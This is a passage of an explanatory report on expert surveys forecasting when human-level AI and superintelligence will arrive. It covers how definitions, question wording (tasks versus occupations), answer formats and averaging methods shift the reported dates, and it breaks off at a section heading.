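# Expert surveys on when superintelligence will arrive, and how its date differs from that of human-level AI

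## What surveys mean by human-level AI and by superintelligence

Since at least 1972, researchers have surveyed experts on when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a given level of ability. That year, the British researcher Donald Michie asked sixty-seven British and American computer scientists how many years would pass before computers showed "intelligence at adult human level". Most later surveys have covered that milestone or something close to it. A few have covered superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every field. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe Michie's poll and report their own 2012–13 survey, which covered both milestones.

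A date from such a survey is a date for whatever the question described, so the definitions come first.

### Two definitions of superintelligence

Two of the surveys that asked about superintelligence drew on slightly different definitions by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2014 book, as Müller and Bostrom quote it, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". His earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Those fields include social skills, wisdom and creativity in science. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, used the 1998 wording in his 2016 survey of Fellows of the AAAI, the main professional society for AI research. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) records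 the question.

The older wording sets the standard at the best human brains, while the 2014 wording refers only to "humans". The difference could matter because a chess program can greatly outperform most people and still lose to a grandmaster.

Neither wording specifies how much better "greatly" or "much" means, or what kind of superiority counts. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the book's third chapter, lists Bostrom's three kinds. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and a quality superintelligence manages intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do. The kind a respondent has in mind affects when they expect superintelligence to arrive. In the 1998 paper, Bostrom used the term "weak superintelligence" for a mind with roughly human abilities and much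 greater speed, and he argued that a few doublings of processor speed would turn human-level AI into one without new software. At one doubling every eighteen months, an eightfold speed-up takes four and a half years. A respondent who accepts this as superintelligence will expect it soon after human-level AI, while one who has the quality kind in mind may expect a much longer delay.

"Virtually all domains" is also vague, because it allows an unspecified number of exceptions, and "cognitive performance" seems to exclude manual work. The older wording explicitly includes social skills, which a respondent thinking mainly of mathematics and programming could overlook. Bostrom deliberately left open whether a superintelligence would run on one computer, a network or cultured brain tissue, and whether it would be conscious. So believing that machines will never be conscious is not in itself a reason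 to answer "never".

Definitions of superintelligence also differ on whether it has to outperform one person or many. Bostrom compared it with individual brains. He denied that companies or the scientific community already qualify, since they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, sets a higher standard. It requires a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The report gives these experts the technology of 2010, because human performance improves with better tools. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence by building one first and then using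 it. Neither of Bostrom's definitions fixes a date for the humans' technology, so respondents have to decide for themselves whether the humans in the comparison have AI assistants.

### From a typical worker to far beyond every human

The lower milestone is no better fixed. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for an AI system with broad, roughly human-level ability, is "a family of related concepts" according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organization RAND. From the easiest to the hardest, the thresholds run roughly like this:

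- **A typical person in most jobs.** This was the human-level milestone of the 2012–13 survey, under the name high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Müller and Bostrom conceded afterwards that they might have done better to specify "most", which could mean most professions or the professions that most working people have. Genewein and colleagues place AGI nearby, at the median human on most cognitive tasks.
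- **A skilled professional.** Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, grade systems by comparing them with people. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the middle levels as the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults.
- **The best human at nearly every cognitive task.** Sarma and colleagues describe one such milestone, "Top human-Expert Dominating AI", which forecasting models use. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) reserves the term "full AGI" for about the same level.
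- **Better than every human, by any margin.** HLMI has stood here since 2016 in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a series led by the research group AI Impacts. So has full automation of labor (FAOL). Both require machines to be cheaper than human workers as well as better, HLMI at every task and FAOL in every occupation. Shanahan (2012) quotes a related term from the philosopher David Chalmers, "AI+", for AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
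- **Far beyond every human.** Bostrom's superintelligence belongs here. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, quotes an ancestor of it from 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
- **Beyond large organizations of experts.** This is the DeepMind bar.

The fourth threshold is called human-level AI in some sources and superintelligence in others. In the AI Impacts surveys, a machine that beats human workers at every task is a human-level milestone. Morris and colleagues use "Artificial Superintelligence" for a general system that outperforms 100% of humans, as shown in the table reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024). Their definition does not require the system to be "greatly" better than humans. Genewein and colleagues set a lower bar,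 granting that a system that only reaches expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence.

How much AI must improve to get from human level to superintelligence depends on how human level is defined. If it means matching the typical worker, machines must still surpass good professionals, then the best professionals, and then pull far ahead. If it means beating every worker at every task, they only have to widen their lead, and a respondent could reasonably think that this takes very little time or none. The gap may also be small because AI's abilities are uneven. Current systems are superhuman at some tasks and weak at others, and Genewein and colleagues infer that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks. AI meets a strict definition of human level only when its weakest skills catch up, and by then its strongest may be well beyond any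 human's.

Adding the delay between human-level AI and superintelligence from one survey to the human-level date from another is risky, even when both surveys use the same term, because the term can have different meanings. In their summary, Sarma and colleagues use "HLMI" for machines that outperform humans at every task, but two chapters later the standard for HLMI is the typical human in most professions. Language models drafted their text, and researchers checked it.

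### A date as a spread of probabilities

Most experts have a probability distribution over years rather than one particular year in mind. They may see some chance that the milestone comes soon, a greater chance that it comes by mid-century, and perhaps some chance that it never comes. A convenient way to express this is the cumulative probability that the milestone has arrived by a given year, which can only stay level or rise over time.

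Surveys usually collect a few points on this curve. Müller and Bostrom asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability that HLMI would exist. Take an invented respondent who answers 2032, 2045 and 2080. She sees:

- a 10% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2032;
- a 40% chance that it arrives after 2032 but by 2045;
- a 40% chance that it arrives after 2045 but by 2080;
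- a 10% chance that it arrives later than 2080 or never.

Her median date is 2045, meaning that she gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by then, with the other 50% covering later arrival or none. She needn't consider 2045 the most likely year. Her answers extend further after the median than before it, with thirteen years between the 10% point and the median and thirty-five between the median and the 90% point. A person who gives a milestone less than a 50% chance of ever happening has no median date.

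For a group, "median date" has two meanings, which can give different years. An analyst can find the year when each respondent's probability reaches 50% and take the median of those years, or combine all the respondents' probability curves into one and find the year when the combined curve reaches 50%.

"Arrival" also needs a definition. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when widely available products use it, and when it affects society. A question about when a machine will "exist" concerns the first of these, and the other two could come years later.

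A conditional probability is the chance of one thing, assuming that another has happened. Suppose a respondent gives human-level AI a 50% chance of existing by 2045 and says that, once it exists, superintelligence has a 60% chance of following within thirty years. This doesn't imply a 60% chance of superintelligence by 2075, because human-level AI may not exist by 2045. If her 60% holds whatever year human-level AI arrives, the chance that it arrives by 2045 and superintelligence follows within thirty years is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. Her probability of superintelligence by 2075 is somewhat higher, since human-level AI could also arrive after 2045 with superintelligence close behind. How much higher depends on the probabilities she gives for other dates.

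### The ordering rule

Anyone who has run a marathon has also run a half marathon, so nobody can sensibly think the marathon more likely. The same logic ties the two AI milestones together. If superintelligence includes human-level ability, then every future with superintelligence by some year is also a future with human-level AI by that year. For one coherent person and any year *y*:

P(superintelligence by *y*) ≤ P(human-level AI by *y*)

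A person's 10%, 50% and 90% years for superintelligence can't be earlier than her matching years for human-level AI, though they can be the same if she expects the two to arrive together. The respondent above, whose median for human-level AI is 2045, could give 2045 or 2070 as her median for superintelligence, but 2040 would contradict her other answer.

A machine far better than everyone at science, strategy and conversation might still be unable to lay bricks, or might do it at a higher price than a bricklayer. It could meet Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence, which concerns cognitive performance, but fall short of full automation of labor, which covers every occupation and requires machines to cost less than human workers. Someone who dates superintelligence before full automation of labor may therefore be consistent. The rule that superintelligence can't arrive before human-level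 AI is safest when human-level AI is defined by a low bar, such as matching a typical human in most cognitive work.

The rule applies to each person's own answers, but surveys often compare answers from different groups. Suppose three people in one group give 2045, 2060 and 2090 as their 50% years for human-level AI, while three people in another group give 2040, 2055 and 2070 for superintelligence. The middle answers are 2060 and 2055, so superintelligence appears to come five years before human-level AI. Each person's answers can still be consistent, because the second group may expect faster progress than the first. If asked about human-level AI, its members might have answered 2035, 2050 and 2060.

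Groups can differ like this for ordinary reasons. Their members may come from different parts of the field. Müller and Bostrom describe one of their groups as often critical of claims of easy progress in AI, and another as committed to the pursuit of general AI. The surveys may also be years apart, and Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts of AGI have moved earlier over the past five years. In small samples, chance alone can produce such differences.

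If the same people answer both questions and each of them puts superintelligence no earlier than human-level AI, the group's median date for superintelligence can't be earlier than its median for human-level AI. A reversed order would mean that at least one person had contradicted themselves or had interpreted the wording so that superintelligence didn't include human-level AI.

### Two ways to ask

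Surveys can date superintelligence in two ways. The first is to ask directly when it will arrive. According to AI Impacts, Etzioni gave the Fellows Bostrom's definition, asked when "we will achieve Superintelligence", and apparently had them choose among a few broad spans of years and "never". The answers need no conversion, but they don't show when respondents expect human-level AI or how long they think it will take to get from there to superintelligence.

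The second route is a gap question, which assumes that human-level AI exists and asks how likely superintelligence is within a given number of years after it. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, then asked for the probability that, within two years and within thirty years of it, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". This target is somewhat easier than the one in Bostrom's own definitions, because it keeps his "greatly" but covers only most professions instead of practically every field. The answers are conditional probabilities, so converting them into calendar dates requires a forecast for human-level AI. They measure the distance from whichever lower threshold the survey used.

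## How the wording of the human-level milestone moves the date

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) gives the clearest evidence that wording moves the date. It randomly assigned each respondent one of two descriptions of nearly the same human-level milestone, one about tasks and the other about occupations. In all four waves, the occupations group gave dates more than half a century later than the tasks group.

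### Two descriptions, assigned at random

ESPAI invites researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 waves. Invitations in 2022 went to authors from NeurIPS and ICML. Four more venues were added in 2023, and their authors held similar opinions. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the 2023 questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, which makes the waves fairly comparable.

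One group of respondents estimated the date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other group estimated the date of full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Both descriptions exclude work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. Both also include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so plumbing would count as automatable once machines could replace every plumber, even if nobody had bought one.

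In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 the FAOL question. Each person gave three points on a probability curve, in one of two answer formats. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. The table gives these dates, with the number of years from the survey in parentheses.

| Answers from | Respondents in the wave | HLMI | FAOL | Difference |
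|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 (45) | 2136 (120) | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 (38) | 2164 (142) | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 (24) | 2116 (93) | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 (18) | 2098 (74) | 56 years |

The dates for the first three waves come from Grace and colleagues. Some accounts give 2059 instead of 2060 as the HLMI date from the 2022 survey. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gave the wait as 37 years and the date as 2059, so the extra year is probably due to rounding.

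*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the results of the 2024 wave. The researchers collected the answers in December 2024. They sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after they excluded people invited by mistake. The dates in the table come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio's report on the results.

Even the newest of these answers are therefore nearly two years old, so the dates are best read as what researchers expected at the time. The difference between the two columns is more durable, since it has appeared in every wave.

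The effect of wording is also large compared with everything else that has moved the dates. In the 2024 wave, asking about occupations instead of tasks put the date back by 56 years, whereas the HLMI date came forward by 19 years between 2016 and 2024, a period that included the arrival of ChatGPT.

The FAOL group's wait was 2.7 times as long as the HLMI group's in 2016, 3.7 times as long in 2022, 3.9 in 2023 and 4.1 in 2024. The ratio rose between 2022 and 2024 even though the difference in years nearly halved. From 2022 to 2023, both waits shrank by a little over a third. Both groups apparently came to expect faster progress, in about the same proportion, but still disagreed about how much progress was still needed.

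The wording can affect the trend as well as the date. From 2016 to 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier and the FAOL date moved 28 years later. Researchers would have seemed either to have barely changed their minds or to have grown much more doubtful, depending on which series a reader followed.

Forecasts for specific tasks changed less. Grace and colleagues included 32 tasks in both their 2022 and 2023 surveys, among them folding laundry and writing a good high-school history essay. The 50% dates for these tasks moved one year earlier on average, while HLMI moved 13 years and FAOL 48. This is partly because most of the tasks were already expected soon. In 2023, respondents gave all but six of 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. But the wait for HLMI fell by about a third, and the same cut to a ten-year wait would be about three years, so the tasks moved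 less even in proportion. Dates for very broad milestones seem to depend more on a respondent's general impression of the field, which can change a lot in a year.

### Why the two dates should nearly coincide

An occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do everything a nurse does, better and more cheaply, the human nurse's only remaining advantage is being human, which both definitions exclude. HLMI should therefore imply FAOL, or very nearly so.

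If anything, the exact wording of the definition makes full automation of labor (FAOL) easier to reach. It requires only that better and cheaper machines "could be built" for each occupation, so the machines needn't exist yet. The definition also calls the work of a whole occupation "the task".

By the ordering rule, FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. In the 2023 survey, however, the pooled forecast for HLMI reached a 10% probability in 2027 and 50% in 2047, while the forecast for FAOL reached 10% only in 2037 and 50% in 2116. No individual respondent was inconsistent, because nobody dated both milestones. The FAOL group is unlikely to have had more cautious members, since respondents were assigned at random and each group had hundreds of people. The same order appeared in four separate waves, which makes that explanation even less likely.

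Averaging doesn't explain the difference either. An average of probability curves gives a lot of weight to the few people who expect a milestone in a thousand years or never, and the FAOL group may include more of them. The median isn't sensitive to them in this way. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 wave, gives median FAOL answers of 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. The median of 100 years for a 50% chance is less than the pooled forecast of 120, but still more than twice the pooled forecast of 45 years for HLMI.

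### What might explain the difference

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know the cause, and according to Portfolio, it was still unclear to the researchers in the 2024 wave. The two questions differed in more than the choice between "task" and "occupation", and some of these differences are more plausible causes than others.

Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". People asked about FAOL could allow for wars, economic collapse and anything else that might stop AI research. This would push their dates later, but it probably explains only a small part of the difference. A straight line between the two HLMI figures from the 2023 survey, 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, gives about a 30% chance of HLMI by 2037. The FAOL forecast for 2037 was 10%. If the milestones were really the same event and only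 disruption separated the forecasts, respondents must have expected disruption to prevent two-thirds of the cases in which machines would otherwise have reached it by 2037, which would be an extremely pessimistic view of the next fourteen years.

Respondents asked about FAOL may also have been thinking about adoption, despite the instruction to disregard it. Sarma and colleagues read the question this way in their 2026 review, where they describe full automation of labor as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". A busy respondent could easily do the same. The instruction may have been harder to follow in the FAOL question because "automation of labor" suggests employers, trade unions and regulators, while "machine intelligence" suggests a laboratory. Someone thinking about adoption could reasonably expect several decades to pass between a machine being able to do a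 job and the job disappearing. The published results don't show how many respondents made this mistake, but a follow-up question about what they had in mind would.

"Task" and "occupation" may also bring different things to mind, even when respondents follow the instructions. To AI researchers, "task" often means something short, well specified and scored. An occupation includes dealing with whatever comes up, remembering what happened last month and taking responsibility when something goes wrong. These are logically tasks too, and HLMI covers them, but a respondent who pictures a long list of benchmarks might leave them out.

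The earlier questions may also have led the FAOL group to give later dates. Respondents first dated the automation of four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then thought of an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated, and dated that before dating FAOL. For example, a respondent who has just written that machines will be able to replace nursery teachers in 2120 can hardly say that they will be able to replace everyone by 2050. The HLMI group never had to look for the hardest case, and may have judged "every task" by thinking of fairly typical ones.

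If this is the main cause, it's not obvious which group gave the better answer. Searching for a last occupation may have corrected an oversight, in which case the HLMI dates are too early by the respondents' own standards. Or it may have fixed their attention on one very difficult job and made the whole milestone seem more remote. The FAOL group got both this sequence of questions and the word "occupation", so the survey can't separate their effects. A future wave could do so by asking half of the FAOL group only the final question, and by asking half of the HLMI group to name the last task before giving a date.

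Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, and projected that rate forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, which is closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This is weak support for the earlier date, because each projection concerns a single area, and AI can't do "every task" until the slowest area reaches human level. On the other hand, the projection ignores acceleration, which most respondents said they had seen.

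The sequence and the different associations of "task" and "occupation" seem the most likely causes, and some confusion about adoption may also contribute. The evidence so far does not show how much each matters.

The dates most often quoted from these surveys are those for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which come from only one of the two groups of respondents. *2022 AI expert survey results*, a forum post announcing the findings, acknowledges that its headline date "biasedly" omits the answers about full automation of labor. Quoting only "2047" or "2042" for human-level AI leaves out a large group of researchers in the same survey who answered a very similar question and gave dates near the end of the century or later.

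Even if the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence were known exactly, the date of superintelligence would depend heavily on which milestone counts as human-level AI. A ten-year gap puts superintelligence in 2052 if it starts from the 2024 wave's HLMI date, but in 2108 if it starts from the FAOL date. ESPAI's questions about what follows human-level AI start from HLMI, so their answers can only be combined with the HLMI date. The choice of milestone also affects comparisons with surveys in which researchers date superintelligence directly. If a similar group of researchers gave 2065, superintelligence would appear to come 23 years after HLMI but 33 years before FAOL.

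### Other wordings, other samples

Other surveys have used easier or stricter milestones, or left out manual work. Comparing them is useful, but most of these comparisons are weaker evidence about the effect of wording than the one within ESPAI, because the respondents and the year also differ.

*Forecasting Extreme Labor Displacement* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2020) reports a survey of people who attended three AI conferences in 2018. The survey asked when AI would be able to automate 90% and 99% of the tasks that humans are paid to do. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of researchers about machines that could do "every or almost every task" that humans can do now. That survey drew on authors from NeurIPS and ICML, the two conferences that ESPAI also used in 2022, and Grace and colleagues count 524 participants.

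In October 2026 the news outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers about AGI. All had published or contributed to papers on AI, including papers without peer review. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report, gives the definition of AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training.

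| Survey | Answers from | Who answered | What AI must be able to do | 50% date or middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" | 2040 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | People at three AI conferences | Automate 90% of paid human tasks | 25 years (2043) |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | The same people | Automate 99% of paid human tasks | 50 years (2068) |
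| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 524 authors from two conferences | "every or almost every task" humans can do now | 2060 |
| Cybernews, reported by Playtech | October 2026 | 103 researchers | A wide range of intellectual tasks, at a well-trained person's level | Three to five years (2029–2031) |

The two rows from Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee are the most informative. The same people answered both questions at the same time, so neither the sample nor the year can explain why one date is later. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% of human tasks doubled the median wait, from 25 years to 50. A definition that allows a few exceptions, as Bostrom's "virtually all domains" does for superintelligence, can therefore give a date decades earlier than one that doesn't.

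Zhang and colleagues' result seems to point the other way. Their milestone, "every or almost every task", is easier to meet than ESPAI's "every task" and doesn't require machines to be cheaper than workers. Yet their date was 2060, practically the same as ESPAI's HLMI dates of 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022. Other differences between the surveys may have cancelled out the effect of the easier wording, or respondents who see only one definition may not take much notice of a word like "almost". Respondents who see 90% and 99% side by side can tell that they are being asked about the difference, and will probably feel that their answers should differ. If so, a survey that asks the same people about human-level AI and superintelligence could produce a wider gap than two surveys of separate groups.

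Müller and Bostrom's date of 2040 is 21 years earlier than the HLMI date of 2061 from the 2016 ESPAI. Their milestone is easier, so an earlier date is expected. However, ESPAI surveyed authors from machine-learning conferences, while one of Müller and Bostrom's four groups came from a community already committed to building general AI. Comparing the two surveys can't show how much of the gap is due to the easier milestone and how much to a more enthusiastic sample.

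The Cybernews survey has the earliest date by a wide margin. Playtech reports that 22.3% of respondents thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years, so the median answer is three to five years. ESPAI's most recent HLMI date is more than a decade later, but its answers are from 2024, and two years of rapid progress could alone explain much of the difference. The Cybernews survey was also a small online survey run by a news outlet, so it may have attracted different people.

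Even so, many of the 22.3% would presumably have given a later date if the question had used ESPAI's wording. It's hard to see how anyone could believe that machines in 2026 do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, including house wiring and surgery, but much easier to believe that a current system handles a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person. A survey can therefore report that AGI has arrived, or nearly arrived, without contradicting an HLMI date in the 2040s.

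A definition can also leave out most human work and still set a very high standard. *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) defines AGI as AI that is better at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists. That standard is well above the ability of a typical professional and, in those fields, close to what other authors call superintelligence. But it doesn't require AI to drive a truck, work in a shop or cost less than an employee. A respondent could reasonably expect Field's AGI before HLMI, and long before FAOL.

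Grace and colleagues report that, when ESPAI asked about single occupations, respondents in 2022 and 2023 expected surgeons, retail salespeople and truck drivers to be automated later than respondents in 2016 had, and AI researchers earlier. Over those years, a survey that defined human-level AI by research ability could therefore have found its expected date moving earlier, while one that defined it by manual and service work found it moving later.

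## How the answer format and the averaging move the date

Two groups given the same definition of human-level AI can give different dates if they answer in different formats. In the 2023 wave of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the predicted wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was twice as long in one answer format as in the other. Analysts can also combine hundreds of answers into one date in several ways.

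### Supplying the years or the probabilities

In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents see probabilities and fill in years, answering a question such as *In how many years do you expect a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI?* (simplified here, like the next example). In the fixed-years format, they see years and fill in probabilities, as in *How likely is HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years?* Both formats collect three points on the same probability curve, so the choice shouldn't matter. Someone who answers 20 years for a 50% chance in one format should answer 50% for 20 years in the other.

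Grace and colleagues randomly assigned half of their respondents to each format and kept each person in one format throughout. The pooled forecast for HLMI reached 50% in 2040, after 17 years, among people given probabilities, and in 2057, after 34 years, among people given years. Combining the two groups gives the usual headline date of 2047. The format therefore moved the date by 17 years, more than the 13-year difference between the combined forecasts of the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Researchers' expectations still shifted between those surveys, since even 34 years is shorter than the combined wait of 37 years in 2022.

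The fixed-years format also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022. The supplement to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* supports the 2016 finding with a regression in which fixed-probabilities answers were about 29% shorter, although the p-value of 0.044 is only just below the usual threshold. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an earlier paper by Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, is therefore a little harsh in saying that no statistical analysis supported the finding. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) found an effect in the same direction in their 2019 survey. They give the reduction as 57%, but their coefficient is on a logarithmic scale and works out at about 43%. They also warn that the result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made. The direction of the effect is well established, but its size is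 less certain.

None of these papers identifies a cause. The 2016 team noted that psychologists had already documented such effects and that there was no clear guidance on which format predicts better, so they averaged the two. The raw answers from 2023 help to narrow the possibilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median answers for HLMI:

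| Format | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10% within 5 years | 50% within 20 years | 90% within 50 years |
| Fixed years | 10% within 10 years | 30% within 20 years | 50% within 40 years |

Curve fitting can't be responsible, because the factor of two is already present in these answers, at both the 10% and the 50% points.

Misreading may contribute to the gap between the two formats. Answers to the fixed-years question should be running totals, but some people probably give the chance of arrival in each separate period instead. Grace and colleagues discarded answers from 206 participants whose probabilities fell over time, which is impossible for a running total. People who made the same mistake but whose numbers happened to rise would have stayed in the data and looked more doubtful than they were. However, the mistake wouldn't affect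 the first figure, since the chance for the first period is the same as the running total. The fixed-years group was already more cautious at ten years, with a median of 10%, while a straight line between the other group's first two answers gives about 23%.

The fixed-probabilities format may also encourage people to assume that HLMI will arrive. Asking for the year by which HLMI has a 90% chance of arriving suggests that there is such a year, whereas a doubter in the fixed-years format can write 5%. This effect should be largest for the 90% point, so it doesn't easily explain why the 10% point was also half as far away in the fixed-probabilities format.

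Respondents may also take a cue from the numbers in the question. Seeing "10, 20 and 40 years" may make a wait of decades seem normal, while an empty box may bring shorter round numbers to mind. This would shift the whole curve, which seems necessary to explain the answers. Some indirect evidence comes from a study cited by Grace and colleagues, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the question. People who saw example odds of unlikely events gave much lower estimates. But those were laypeople estimating tiny probabilities. A better test would be to give half of the fixed-years group 5, 10 and 20 years instead.

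The effect makes it harder to compare results with surveys that used only one format. Müller and Bostrom used fixed probabilities for their HLMI question, which may be another reason their date is earlier than the 2016 ESPAI's.

### From three points to one date

To combine the answers, Grace and colleagues first fit a gamma curve to each respondent's three points. The curve starts at zero on the date of the survey and rises towards 100%. One number sets its shape, and another stretches it over a longer or shorter time. The software chooses the two numbers that minimize the squared differences between the curve and the three stated probabilities.

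The second step is to average the curves. If *F*₁(*t*) is the first respondent's probability that HLMI arrives within *t* years, and there are *n* respondents, the pooled probability is:

P(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*

The 50% date is the year in which P(*t*) reaches 50%.

In an invented example, three respondents give 50% years that are 15, 20 and 200 years away. To keep the arithmetic simple, the probability that the AI has not yet arrived halves every 15 years for the first respondent, every 20 for the second and every 200 for the third. These are all gamma curves.

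| Years after the survey | First respondent | Second respondent | Third respondent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 29% | 3% | 23% |
| 20 | 60% | 50% | 7% | 39% |
| 30 | 75% | 65% | 10% | 50% |

The median of the three 50% years is 20 years, but the average curve takes 30 years to reach 50%. The third respondent adds very little probability in the first few decades, so the other two have to be well past 50% before the average reaches 50%. If her 50% year were 2,000 years away, the median would still be 20 years and the average curve would reach 50% in about 34 years, but the mean of the three 50% years would jump from 78 years to 678.

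In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040, but the mean was 2081. Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, so extreme answers could only pull the mean later.

ESPAI's method is less sensitive, and its pooled date can also fall before the median answer. In 2023, the pooled waits were 17 and 34 years, while the median raw answers were 20 and 40. Zhang and colleagues also tried drawing a single group curve from the median of everyone's shape numbers and the median of everyone's scale numbers. The 50% date from their own survey stayed close to 2060, and the one from the 2016 survey moved only from 2061 to 2058. The choice of method matters more for the 10% and 90% dates, because the median-based curve is steeper.

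Gamma curves don't always fit well. They have two adjustable numbers, so they can match two points exactly but usually not three. In one example from Adamczewski, a respondent gave HLMI or another milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the chance was 99.98% on the fitted curve. But when he used more flexible curves that passed through all three points, the group forecast hardly changed.

The problem is more serious when the 50% date lies beyond the years in the question. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the latest date in the fixed-years question was 50 years away, and the median probability for that date was only 10%. For at least half of the people asked that question, the 50% date therefore comes from the analysts' extension of the curve. The difference between HLMI and FAOL doesn't depend on this extension, because it also appears in the fixed-probabilities format, where people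 gave their own 50% dates. The median answers there were 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL.

### Adamczewski's single forecast

Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two descriptions of the same event and pools the answers to both. He gives the two questions equal weight, although more than twice as many people answered the one about HLMI. He also takes the middle respondent's probability for each year instead of the average. His results for 2023 look quite different from the earlier ones:

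| Forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average of curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average of curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median of curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The original paper gives 2116 for the 50% date of FAOL.)

The 80% dates show how much the averaging matters. The combined date of 2103 is seven years earlier than the date for HLMI alone, even though adding the later FAOL answers should make it later. This happens because people who expect an extremely long wait can keep an average below 80% for centuries. Adamczewski chose the median mainly because it gives the same answer whether one combines probabilities or years, and he has very low confidence that it is the better choice.

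He is much more confident that reports should show how far experts disagree, and he advises against reducing the survey to a single median year. The middle half of respondents' estimates ranged from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% for automation by 2103. Opinion on FAOL is especially divided. For both 2080 and 2100, one cluster of respondents is near 0% and another is near 100%. A median year can easily fall between two such clusters, at a date that few people consider likely. For a one-sentence summary, he suggests saying that automation of all tasks or occupations is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103.

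His other concern is selective quotation. He looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the later FAOL date. A combined forecast would prevent this.

The advice to quote two points on the curve seems right, since it takes only a few more words and makes the uncertainty obvious. The case for pooling HLMI and FAOL is weaker, because the two questions have different definitions and instructions. Adamczewski points out that the original authors already pool the two answer formats, so anyone who objects to combining different questions should object to that too, but both formats concern the same event. If respondents had different events in mind for HLMI and FAOL, the pooled date of 2073 applies to neither. It also can't be combined with ESPAI's gap questions, which start from HLMI.

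AI Impacts published the reanalysis on its site, and Adamczewski says it plans to use his code for future waves. The 2024 wave's results still included separate dates for HLMI and FAOL.

### Time bands and "never"

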